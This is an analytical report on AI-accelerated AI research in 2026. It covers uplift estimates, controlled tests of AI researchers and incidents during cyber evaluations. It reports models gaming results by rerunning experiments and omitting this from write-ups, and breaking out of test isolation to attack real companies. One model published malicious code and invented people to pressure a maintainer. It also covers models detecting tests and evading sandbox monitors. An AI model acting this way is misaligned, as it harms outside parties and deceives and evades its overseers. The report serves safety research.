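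In a METR note, Thomas Kwa tried to work out what eight times as much code implies for a researcher's total output. Others at METR disagree with his assumptions and conclusion. Claude checked the mathematics, but no second person did.

Kwa assumes that researchers used to spend half their time coding and that AI helps only with coding. In the simplest model, research output rises by the square root of the increase in code, so eight times as much code gives 2.83 times as much research. This labour uplift hardly changes if code is a better or worse substitute for other work. If code is a poor substitute, researchers shift their time to other tasks as coding gets easier. They might then spend only 17% of their time coding and have to code 23 times as fast to write eight times as much, and the uplift would be 2.75. If code is a very good substitute, they spend 95% of their time on it, so they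 need to code only 4.2 times as fast, and the uplift is 3.07.

A more realistic version, in which AI helps less with important code than with unimportant code, gives 2.3 to 2.7. Kwa's central guess is 2.5.

The weakest assumption is that a line of code is worth as much as it used to be. In an earlier METR trial, developers wrote somewhere between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines per task when allowed to use AI. If Anthropic's code has become 1.83 times as wordy, the trial's central estimate, the real increase in output is about 4.4 times, and the uplift in Kwa's more realistic version falls to around 2. He doubts that wordiness explains most of the rise, because output went from 2.5 times the old level in late 2025 to 5.8 times in the next quarter, and AI was already writing most of the code in both periods. Researchers may also write code they barely need. Kwa's examples from METR include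 a tool that diagrams how a project's tasks depend on one another.

These objections could bring the uplift below two, but Kwa thinks this is unlikely because at least one of them would need to have a very large effect. Any help that AI gives with reading, planning or analysis would increase the uplift. For example, a 1.3-fold gain on everything except coding would raise the simplest estimate from 2.83 to 3.22.

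Kwa's figure is 2.5 and Cotra's is about 10. They refer to different dates, and Kwa counts only coding, but research compute may account for much of the gap. A labour uplift of 2.5 with no extra compute speeds up algorithmic progress only about 1.7 times, too little to double overall progress by Cotra's reasoning. With 2.5 times as much research compute as well, algorithmic progress speeds up 2.5 times, which is enough at the low end of her first range. Anthropic could settle much of this question by publishing how its research compute has grown.

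The share of research that Claude leads shows who does the work, but not how much faster it gets done. That share rose from under 1% in February 2026 to about 26% in August, by Claude's own grading. A task that Claude leads might take a tenth of the time, or the same time with less effort from staff. Mowshowitz cites an extrapolation by Benjamin Todd in which Claude leads Anthropic's internal research by mid-2027 and the research is plausibly near full automation by the end of that year. For that to happen, the remaining tasks would have to be as easy for Claude to take over as the first 26% were. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without people, although staff described "signs of life" there.

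### Google DeepMind

METR studied one company, and the clearest figures from another, Google, suggest a different conclusion. Google published its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) in October 2026, alongside the new model. According to *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), from the news outlet Decrypt, Google DeepMind reported that month that AI had not significantly sped up its progress, even though AI wrote most of its production code. The company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and a person still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. Argon scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more compute and investment.

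If AI can write most of a company's code without much effect on its rate of progress, code is a poor measure of research acceleration, which is a reason for caution about Anthropic's eightfold figure. This doesn't contradict METR's estimate, because Google DeepMind and Anthropic use different indices and may use AI in different ways. Google DeepMind could also have been a few months behind in automating its research.

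Its chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, soon gave a different impression. *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (Faisal, 2026) reports that, in a *Financial Times* interview published on 29 November, he called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the quality of the Gemini 4 models and the speed of their release. Google had released four of them between 13 October and 18 November. Kavukcuoglu used "recursive self-improvement" broadly, to mean AI that helps researchers design, tune and debug its successors, and did not say that the process runs without people.

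Both statements can be true. AI might have helped with every Gemini 4 model while the index stayed close to its old trend, and releasing four versions in five weeks does not mean the best one improved faster. The situation may also have changed within weeks. The October figures deserve more weight for now because they are based on a measured trend, whereas the interview included no number for AI's contribution.

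### How earlier forecasts compare

Several forecasters had expected a slower year. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, according to Mowshowitz. When Anthropic's staff reported that AI had made them four times as productive, he objected in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* that the company had not made clear what this meant. He proposed a strict test of whether Anthropic would be equally happy if it had no AI but its employees did everything, including meetings, four times as fast. He thought this very unlikely.

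METR's central estimate is well above Greenblatt's range, but the estimate that includes all developers' models, 1.4, is only just above it. Whether he was badly wrong or nearly right depends on a choice of method that is still unsettled. His test remains good, since neither lines of code nor a Slack poll comes close to meeting it.

*METR Time Horizons*, another forecast, from early 2026, predicted that growth in the length of task AI can complete would probably return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027. That length was growing about tenfold a year, compared with about threefold before 2024. The forecast expected growth to slow once reinforcement learning took up a sizeable share of compute and companies could no longer expand it so quickly. Anthropic's index shows no such slowdown by October 2026, although it measures something different and the forecast also covers 2027.

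*AI 2027*, a scenario that a group of forecasters published in April 2025, has AI automating AI research during 2027. It is the best-known fast forecast, but even it may have been too slow, since Mowshowitz puts METR's result several months ahead of its timeline. The later steps won't necessarily come early too, because they require AI to take over choosing research directions, where there is the least evidence of progress.

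Anthropic's public estimates also changed during the year. In April it described the acceleration from AI as "well short of" a sustained doubling. In August it stated in a public document that AI had not yet sped up its research by a factor of 2. Brinsa reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below 2, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of its leading indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) calls it plausible that the company's July models had already crossed its early warning threshold. Mowshowitz traces the published figure from at least 1.5 in late September, through about 1.7 in the documentation for a smaller model, to METR's 1.9 in November.

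Outsiders who relied on Anthropic's public statements would therefore have underestimated the pace for at least part of 2026. Much of the later increase came from adding unreleased models to the index, and only the company knew how capable those were.

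## Controlled tests of AI as a researcher

Anthropic's faster progress is evidence that AI helps people do research, but an inability argument depends on what a model can do without people. Companies already make such arguments. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), for example, reports that none of the three GPT-5.6 models launched in July reaches the company's High threshold for AI self-improvement. Outside researchers can examine claims like this by giving a model a research problem and a budget and having it work without help.

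### Rediscovering a training method

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes InnovationEval, a test by Epoch AI. Epoch AI chose a recent paper that the models had never seen, which introduced Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a technique in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each had 3,000 hours on a training chip and no internet access, and had to invent a method that beat a strong existing one. Epoch AI then compared each model's gain with SDPO's. For example, if SDPO raised a score from 50 to 60 and a model's method raised it from 50 to 53, the model would have achieved 30% of SDPO's gain.

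On a generous reading, Sol achieved 35%. But its method made training much slower, and the figure fell to 15% when Epoch AI compared scores after similar training times and excluded gains made outside the task's rules. Even that improvement seems to have come from copying methods Sol already knew. Fable 5's method brought no improvement.

Both models made their results look better than they were. When they got stuck, they repeated almost identical training runs and benefited from the luckiest ones. Training involves chance, so if the scores of identical runs have a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten will on average be about 1.5 points above the true value. The transcripts show that both models recognised this effect. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but mentioned them only in passing in its write-up, and Sol left them out. Owen and Bye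 can't say whether this was deliberate cheating or confusion. Either way, a person has to check all the work, which uses up some of the time that automation saves. Staff who relied on the write-ups to monitor the models would have believed that both methods worked.

Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, had probably seen the SDPO paper in training, but this helped less than one might expect. Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding SDPO without saying so, and still fell short of the original. Fable 5.1 started to build SDPO but gave up after several bad experiments. The difficulty therefore seems to lie in carrying out a good idea as well as in coming up with one.

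One technique from one paper is limited evidence for a general claim, but Prime Intellect, an AI company, found something similar when it ran research agents without internet access. Although the models differed greatly in how well they chose experiments and interpreted noisy results, none produced a fundamentally new method.

### Two unpublished research questions

InnovationEval still gave the agents a number to improve. Most research questions don't come with one, so *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. For each question, an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model use, credit for chips and full internet access to produce its own paper. The original authors graded the agents' papers as conference reviewers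 would, giving overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

The two agents did all the engineering without help, and their first ideas closely resembled the authors' own. They tested those ideas on small datasets, some of them artificial, and presented weak negative results as real findings. Both agents dropped their most ambitious aims within ten hours and never fundamentally changed course after that. Each finished with more than half of its model budget unspent.

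The agents sent their drafts to AI reviewers dozens of times and never received an acceptance. The reviewers found many of the problems that the human authors later raised, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats to their findings, although they needed to redesign the study.

Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew that AI had written them. The graders may also have preferred their own approach to the question. Kirgis and colleagues accepted these risks because blind review is so inconsistent that about half of the papers NeurIPS accepts would be rejected if the conference repeated the process. Bias could get a borderline paper rejected, but it seems unlikely to explain scores this low, and both papers also broke the conference's technical requirements. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the tests with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's own agent software, they saw nearly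 all the same failures.

Both this study and Epoch AI's used released models as their developers supplied them. To make a careful inability argument, researchers would first train the model on the task, as Clymer and colleagues recommend, because an agent that leaves half its budget unused may be capable of more than it achieved. Training might quickly teach an agent to use all its time, but it is much less clear that it could quickly teach the agent when to abandon an idea.

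### Research taste

Researchers often use "taste" to mean the judgement of which problems and methods are worth pursuing. In *IdeaTaste* (2026), AI agents read a field's literature up to the end of 2025 and wrote research proposals, producing more than 90,000 across all fields. The researchers compared these with the papers that people in the same fields published in 2026. The agents were better at finding the directions people took than at choosing the concrete approaches. This comparison could penalise good ideas that nobody had yet had, so experts also rated proposals and papers without knowing which were which. The AI proposals that matched no human paper received the lowest ratings, which suggests that they were mostly weaker ideas rather than good ones that people had missed.

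The agents in *IdeaTaste* had to judge an approach before anyone had tried it. Companies need this judgement most for experiments that are too expensive to run several times, such as large training runs.

### When a model fills the test

METR's best-known measure of AI ability is the time horizon, the task length at which a model has a 50% chance of success. METR estimates how long each task takes a human expert, then fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from that time (*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*). The newsletter Import AI (2026) lists horizons of about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5 in 2022, 40 minutes for o1 in 2024 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in 2026. The horizon measures task difficulty, so a 12-hour horizon does not mean that the model needs 12 hours or can work unsupervised for that long.

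By early 2026 METR was running out of hard tasks. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), most of the original tasks took people eight hours or less, and even an enlarged set was "nearly saturated", meaning the best models could do almost all of it. An inability argument relies on the tasks a model fails, so it has less evidence behind it as models fail fewer tasks.

A simplified version of METR's curve shows how quickly this happens. Let t be the time a person needs for a task and H the model's time horizon:

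chance of success = 1 / (1 + t/H)

Suppose a test has 20 tasks that each take a person eight hours.

| Time horizon | Chance of passing each task | Expected passes out of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 8 hours | 50% | 10 |
| 24 hours | 75% | 15 |
| 48 hours | 86% | 17.1 |
| 96 hours | 92% | 18.5 |

Tripling the horizon from 8 to 24 hours adds five passes, which testers would notice. Doubling it from 48 to 96 hours adds fewer than one and a half, and luck often changes the score by that much. Horizons doubled about every seven months in METR's early data, but more recently they have doubled about every four. A company using this test might therefore miss four months of progress, which would be most of a six-month safety margin. If a model passes all 20 tasks, the result gives only a lower bound on its capability.

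In June 2026, before the release of Claude Mythos 5, METR tested the model on 38 of its hardest software tasks (METR, 2026). The model solved some that had defeated every public model METR had tried, and METR could not use these tasks to set an upper bound on its ability. METR still judged that Mythos 5 probably could not "fully and reliably" automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. On a separate open-ended research task, the model had chosen poor measures of success and prioritized the wrong information. The other results, and a little evidence from Anthropic, were consistent with an advance roughly on the usual trend.

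That is a reasonable judgement, and METR said that a more confident one would need more time, tests and information. But the judgement relies partly on the model being close to the trend, and the inability argument is most needed when a model has jumped ahead of the trend. A test that still had many tasks too hard for existing models could reveal such a jump directly.

Other problems appeared later that month, when METR (2026) tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon and found that the estimate depended heavily on how it handled the results. In November, METR published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR added much longer tasks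 and some that require judgement. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff considered useful. In another, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

Open-ended tasks leave more room for models to fail, but people have to grade them, which is slow and less objective. AI's failure to design useful evaluations also matters for safety. If AI can't yet write tests to replace the saturated ones, people must, and they may not write them as fast as the models improve.

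A near-perfect score on a test doesn't show that a model can do the real job. METR found in March 2026 that maintainers of software projects would have rejected about half of the AI-written code changes that passed a popular benchmark's automatic tests. More recently, Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on real tasks from Epoch AI's work, and none met the organisation's standard for an employee. A model can therefore exceed what the available tests can measure and still be unable to replace a researcher. In that case the inability argument may be correct, but the company would need other evidence for it.

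### Safety research and capability research

Companies hope that if agents speed up capabilities research, they will speed up safety research too. The most encouraging test so far is in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026). The researchers chose ten kinds of bad behaviour that benchmarks can already measure, including deception, leaking private information and sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief). They asked agents to reduce each one in a small open model.

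Five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each failure for up to 48 hours. An agent would propose a training method, describe it before seeing any results, train the model for about half an hour and post the score for the others to build on. The score was the share of the gap to perfect behaviour that the method closed, combined over three to five benchmarks using a geometric mean, so a method had to improve on every benchmark to score above zero. For example, a method that closed 80% of the gap on two benchmarks and none on a third would have an ordinary average of 53% but a geometric mean of zero.

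The best methods reduced all ten failures. They also worked on a benchmark that the agents never saw and on models up to 4.7 times as large. Twenty-eight experienced safety researchers proposed 30 methods for seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human proposal on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. An agent cost about $4 an hour, while the researchers earned $150.

The comparison's design favoured the agents. The human researchers had up to eight hours to develop an idea and could not revise it after seeing how it performed, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 scored attempts and so included some luck. Chen and colleagues therefore don't treat the comparison as a direct contest. Their monitors also found cheating in 2.4% of 1,601 runs, or about 38. Some agents had resubmitted an unchanged method to try to get a higher score by chance, much as the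 models did in Epoch AI's test. The team excluded the runs with cheating, but the 2.4% includes only the cheating they detected.

AI did much worse at judging which safety research is worth doing. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 write proposals for safety experiments, which experienced researchers scored and discussed. The study kept 92 pairs of proposals where the researchers strongly preferred one, and estimated that another human researcher would agree with that preference 77% of the time. Claude Fable 5 agreed 60% of the time, and guessing would give 50%. With only 92 pairs, the margin of error is about ten percentage points either way, so Fable 5 was fairly clearly worse than the researchers, but there is only weak evidence that it was better than guessing.

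A low score could also mean that a model disagrees with the researchers and is right. *TASTE* can't detect this, because it uses the researchers' preferences as the correct answers.

These results and the agents' failure on the two NeurIPS questions suggest that the main division is between work a program can score and work that needs human judgement, and both kinds exist in safety and capability research. In *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench*, frmsaul (2026) calls the first kind "number-go-up" tasks and argues that people can delegate them even to AI systems they do not fully trust. People would still have to decide which numbers matter. That decision is important, since in Chen and colleagues' experiment, when the agents improved a model on only one benchmark, the gains did not carry over to others.

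AI will therefore probably take over scorable work first in both fields, which fits Lermen's expectation that automation will help capabilities more than alignment. Some of the most important safety questions have no score, such as whether a technique will still work on a much smarter model. A company could use agents to fix every failure it knows how to measure without being better prepared for other failures.

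### How research can speed up anyway

In a randomised trial METR ran in early 2025, AI coding tools made experienced open-source developers slower. METR's later data suggest that newer models speed developers up, but it no longer trusts the method. Some developers refused to take part, or kept certain tasks out of the study, because they expected AI to help and did not want to work without it. Others now run several agents at once, which makes the time each task takes hard to interpret.

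Leaving out such tasks can hide a large part of the benefit. Suppose a developer has ten one-hour tasks, and AI would cut five of them to 20 minutes each and not affect the rest. With AI, all ten would take 6 hours 40 minutes instead of 10 hours, a speed-up of 1.5 times. If the developer keeps three of the tasks that AI speeds up out of the study, the remaining seven take 5 hours 40 minutes instead of 7 hours, and the measured speed-up is only about 1.2 times.

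METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) reports a pilot that avoids this problem by giving everyone the same task, making a training script run faster. METR randomly assigned each participant either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours of active work to reach the result that those with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up from the newer model alone. But the task had a clear score, and AI helps most with that kind of work.

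Such gains help explain how METR could estimate that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled while agents still failed to complete research projects. An agent working alone must succeed at every stage. Suppose a project has five stages, and an agent succeeds 95% of the time at four of them but only 10% of the time at the fifth, choosing the approach. It completes about 8% of its projects. If a person who is right 90% of the time chooses the approach instead, about 73% of projects succeed. If the other four stages used to take 80% of the researchers' time, each person could also handle up to five times as many projects, as long as there was enough compute and the agents' work needed little checking.

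OpenAI's experience with GPT-5.6 Sol shows the same contrast. The Decoder reports that Sol post-trained a smaller model called Luna (gave it further training after its main training run) from a fairly vague instruction, and OpenAI said this saved its researchers several weeks. But Sol achieved only 15% of SDPO's gain when Epoch AI asked for a new method. Post-training a smaller model can save a lot of work without requiring a new method. The tests also used public models, while METR's estimate of Anthropic's pace included unreleased models that may be better researchers.

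More detailed records could show where the gains come from. Epoch AI has divided AI research into more than sixty tasks and rated from 0 to 5 how far current systems automate each one. If researchers updated the ratings regularly, they could see whether AI was starting to choose research directions or only getting faster at engineering.

In a safety case, the failures in these tests support the narrow claim that the models tested could not run a research programme by themselves. They are not evidence against sabotage, because a model that can do all the engineering on a project has many opportunities to introduce a subtle flaw.

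## Incidents and behaviour under test

In 2026, several AI models took harmful actions against real people and companies during tests that the designers thought were safe. These incidents show what the testers had taken for granted and how long they took to discover a mistake. There were too few incidents, in settings too unusual, to show how often such behaviour occurs.

### Four incidents at Anthropic

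On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Anthropic began checking its own tests two days later. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, reports that staff checked 141,006 test runs and found three incidents in which a Claude model had gained unauthorised access to an outside organisation's systems. Anthropic disclosed a fourth in September.

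All four incidents happened in capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a simulated network and retrieve a hidden piece of data. The models were told that they had no internet access. Anthropic and the outside firm that built the exercises both believed this, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. The models also ran without the filters that normally block cyberattacks, because the aim was to measure what they could do, so isolation was the main protection for people outside the exercises.

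| Model | What it did | How the run ended |
|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Tried to give up an impossible task, could not, and entered outside systems | It used up its budget |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (four runs) | Attacked a real company with almost the same name as the fictional target | The company's system stopped responding |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package, which 15 outside systems installed | The session timed out |
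| Internal research model | Entered an outside company's system after its own target shut down | It recognised a real company and stopped |

Only the research model stopped because it noticed that its target was real, and this may have been luck. Anthropic replayed the end of that run many times, for up to ten actions each, and the model backed off in 5.5% of the replays.

Nobody noticed any of the incidents while they were happening. The earliest of the first three took place in April, about three months before the review. The fourth took place in January and came to light in August. Anthropic reached two of the three organisations affected by the first three incidents, and neither had detected the activity.

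For the July review, Anthropic used AI agents to search for runs with possible internet access. The search missed a set of runs that included the January incident. Staff found these runs while gathering transcripts for METR, which had agreed to investigate independently. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, roughly 3,400 times as many as before. A first pass flagged 9.2 million for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. This search found the same four incidents and no others of similar severity.

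That is reassuring, but finding four known incidents is an easy test of a search. A search that caught only 80% of such incidents would still find all four about 41% of the time. Anthropic also knew about these four when it designed the search. The result further depends on Claude recognising misconduct by other versions of Claude.

### From operational failure to misalignment

In July, Anthropic considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, largely because the models had written that their surroundings were simulated. By September, it thought it had trusted those statements too much, and it attributed the behaviour to recklessness and biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue its task.

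The evidence for bias is strongest for Mythos 5. Researchers showed fresh copies of the model each piece of output from the run in isolation, and the copies judged 79% of it to come from real systems. During the run, the model clearly concluded this in about 1% of its actions. When researchers edited the record to make the network look more real, the model acknowledged more often that the network might be real, but continued with its plan about as often as before. It dropped the plan only when the record included an explicit statement that the target was a live machine on the public internet.

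Anthropic also tried reminding the model of the limits of its task. The model stopped 90% of the time when the reminder came immediately before its next step, but only 40% of the time when it came three steps earlier. An instruction given at the start of a long task may therefore have little effect hours later, and these runs lasted 10 to 34 hours.

Anthropic tested its newer monitors on the records of the first three incidents. The monitors that block actions as they happen caught the behaviour reliably. A monitor that reviews records afterwards would probably have missed the Mythos 5 incident, and Anthropic concluded that a model's biased written reasoning can also mislead a monitor that reads it.

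Alignment tests before release had not revealed this behaviour. At launch, Anthropic described Mythos 5's behaviour in those tests as roughly comparable to that of Opus 4.8. The company later built simulated exercises resembling the incidents, in which Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 39% for Opus 4.8. The original tests had not included a cybersecurity exercise with no permitted solution and mixed signals about whether it was real.

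### The UK government's test

AISI deliberately gave the models internet access and switched off their cyber filters to measure what a capable attacker might achieve with them. It had judged this risk acceptable for earlier models, and admits that it did not revisit the decision quickly enough as models improved. It had also thought that models with alignment training would not need to be told to leave real people alone.

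Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in nine of its 43 runs (21%), and that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did so in one of 35. These rates are a poor guide to other settings. In some runs, faulty instructions made the task look impossible without breaking the rules, although the behaviour also occurred in runs with correct instructions. The runs were also not fully independent, because one agent left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, and later agents found and used what it had left.

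In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public open-source project and invented people to press the project's maintainer to accept the change. When someone challenged the code in public, the model edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer refused the change. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but it says that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided and that avoiding it depended on human vigilance.

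AISI ended all the runs within an hour of a security alert on 28 July, but the unsanctioned behaviour had begun on 25 July. AISI had no monitor designed to watch the test as it ran, so the alert came from general security monitoring, which had picked up unusual data transfers.

AISI's researchers later recreated the situation in simulation. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) found that the model often gave invalid reasons for concluding that its human targets were simulated. The model also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. The problem was most prominent in Mythos 5, but models from other companies gave similar results, so replacing one model would not remove it.

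### OpenAI's pauses

Monitoring worked well in one case at OpenAI that same summer. The company reported that an internal model, designed to work alone for very long periods, had behaved in unwanted ways that its deployment tests had missed. Staff noticed because they had limited the model's use and were monitoring it. They then paused access and wrote new tests.

After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks and tightened its monitoring. Fortune (2026) reported in August that new tools would alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting concerning activity. Staff would then have 30 minutes to establish that the alert was a false alarm, or else pause the training run or test. Any pause should therefore begin within an hour of detection, but the rule does not limit how long activity might continue undetected.

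In September, an OpenAI research model gained limited internet access. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, and it now runs frontier training with no live internet access. A monitoring argument depends on how soon people find out that something has gone wrong and whether they then act. The eleven-day pause suggests that OpenAI took the failure seriously, but it doesn't show how soon the company found out.

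### Why none was a joint failure

In several of these incidents, a barrier was missing or failed, and the problem was detected late. Monitoring is of little use as a second safeguard if people neglect it because they trust the barrier. This may have happened at Anthropic, where staff mistakenly thought the exercises were sealed off from the internet. They therefore did not check the connection carefully, and they would also have seen less need to watch the runs live.

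None of the incidents was a full joint failure, though, because none disproved the inability argument. Breaking into a company's database is serious but far from a catastrophe. Even a model that never refused a harmful action would need much more ability to take lasting control of its developer's research, and none of these incidents shows that the models had it.

The monitoring argument did not get a full test either. It relies on the monitors a company uses in its ordinary work, whereas Anthropic and AISI had deliberately removed some safeguards and had not yet built others. Anthropic also found no attempt to evade oversight in its four incidents. The models left long written records, which let investigators reconstruct the events months later, but a model trying to sabotage its successor would have reason to leave much less.

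This is only partly reassuring. The damage was limited partly because the models were trying to finish an exercise, and luck and alert strangers also helped. Outside testers have also found gaps in AI companies' internal monitoring. If a much more capable model behaved similarly, a delay of three days, let alone seven months, could be enough for a joint failure.

### Models that suspect a test

Anthropic has added exercises based on the incidents to its pre-release tests. These exercises will be informative only if models behave in them roughly as they would elsewhere. This is doubtful because of evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it may be in a test. AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026) reports that OpenAI's newer models can often detect when they are in a test.

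AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that, in AISI's tests, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation. Other published figures are much lower, partly because they measure different things.

| Model | What the figure counts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | Suspects a test without writing so | about 29% |
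| Claude Opus 5 | Internal signs that awareness of a test affected a choice | 32% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | The same | 35% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | The same | 36% |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | The same | 43% |
| Claude Mythos 5.2, pre-release | Considers that it might be in an alignment evaluation | 96% |

The figure for Mythos Preview comes from Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules*. The next four are Anthropic's, as reported by cheema (2026) in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*. Only those four are directly comparable, and they show a modest rise. An AI investigator examined the patterns inside each model and an AI judge scored the findings, so the four figures also depend on how well those tools work.

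A model that considers whether it is being tested has not necessarily concluded that it is, and if it is equally suspicious in ordinary work, it might behave the same way there. But suppose it is much less suspicious in ordinary work, and that AISI ran 500 tests. If the model considered the possibility of a test in 96% of them, only 20 would remain in which it had not. If it misbehaved in 10% of such cases, there would be a 12% chance of seeing no misbehaviour in those 20, and the other 480 runs might reveal nothing about how the model behaves when it does not suspect a test.

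The main complaint from cheema is that Anthropic reports how often Mythos 5.2 showed awareness of a test but gives little or no estimate of how that awareness changed the model's behaviour. It could make behaviour better or worse. In Anthropic's simulated exercises, models took severely harmful actions only when they had written that at least some of their surroundings were fake. A model that thinks its victims are imaginary may be more willing to attack them, while a model that thinks its conduct is being judged may behave unusually well. A test would overstate the danger of the first model and understate that of the second.

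### Better training or better guessing

In the simulated exercises, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 33% for Mythos 5.1 and 31% for Claude Opus 5, both newer models. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic suggests that better alignment training may have contributed to such improvements. AISI also found that newer models behaved much better, but could not rule out that the models were cautious because they recognised they were being evaluated.

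Anthropic researchers took a partly trained version of Mythos 5 and continued its training with more exercises that reward a model for respecting limits, for example by accepting failure when it meets a legitimate obstacle. On a 1 to 10 scale of biased reasoning, where 1 is best, this version averaged about 2.8, compared with about 4.1 for the released Mythos 5. Anthropic had left early versions of such exercises out of the released model, which staff found more usable than the alternative. It now considers leaving them out a mistake.

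Because both versions came from the same partly trained model, this comparison is good evidence that training changed the behaviour, but weaker evidence of why. The scores came from simulated scenarios, and training on artificial obstacles might teach a model to recognise artificial obstacles as well as to respect real ones. Anthropic's other results count somewhat against this explanation. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 concluded less often than Mythos 5 that they were in a simulation, and were less likely to do serious harm when they did reach that conclusion. But those results rely on what the models wrote, which the investigation of Mythos 5 had shown can be misleading.

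A small outside experiment suggests that the effect of telling a model it is being tested may differ between models. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave models a task with a deliberate opportunity to cheat, with and without a line identifying the setting as a benchmark of agent behaviour. Fable 5.1, the general-release counterpart of Mythos 5.1, cheated in 57% of runs without the line and 53% with it. Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs without the line and 7% with it.

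Fable 5.2 also had a cheating rate near zero in most of the other traps peralice's team built. It did cheat on an ordinary programming benchmark with an exploitable flaw. In peralice's tentative view, it lies and exploits weak grading about as much as Opus 5.5 does, and has improved mainly at avoiding traps it can recognise. The experiment took only a couple of days and covered few tasks, so the results are inconclusive. They are consistent with training explaining much of the improvement up to Mythos 5.1, and recognition of tests explaining more of it in the 5.2 models.

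Järviniemi and colleagues conclude that testers should treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when a model has written that it is in a simulation. Good behaviour needs more cautious interpretation. A company could repeat each test with and without signs that it is a test, as peralice did, and report the difference. It could also compare test results with records of ordinary use, where a model has less reason to suspect a test, although serious misconduct may be too rare there to measure.

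How much the disagreement matters depends on how well a model could evade a monitor if it tried. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, found that many of the properties that let monitors catch misbehaviour are weakening, some faster than AISI had anticipated. In one experiment, AISI had models try to leave a simulated sandbox, an environment that restricts what they can reach, while a monitor watched their actions but not their reasoning. The Chinese news outlet 凤凰网 reported in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) that in the least protected sandbox, 45% of attempts by a pre-release Mythos 5.2 succeeded without an alert, compared with less than 15% for models tested earlier.

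The model refused to try in 64% of runs, so it escaped undetected in only about 16% of all runs. If it refused because of its training, it would probably also refuse in ordinary work, and 16% is the more relevant figure. If it refused because it suspected a test, the rate outside a test could be closer to 45%.

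## Company risk reports and their outside reviews

In August 2026, Anthropic published its *Risk Report* (2026), a 186-page assessment of how its own models might cause a catastrophe. It is the fullest public example of a two-layer safety case, although the company does not call it that. One section argues that misaligned models, which pursue aims or act in ways their developer would reject, are unlikely to do catastrophic damage. Another covers automated research. METR reviewed both sections, having earlier reviewed the automated-research section of the February edition. Each time, it agreed that the risk was low but disputed important parts of the argument.

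### The models and dangers in the August report

Anthropic assessed its models as they stood on 15 July 2026, chiefly Claude Mythos 5 and a more capable, unreleased model called Model 2. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) reported that staff used Model 2 heavily to write software, generate training data and automate other engineering. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that Anthropic has no plans to release it. A safety case covering only released models would therefore have left out the model with the best opportunities to influence its successors.

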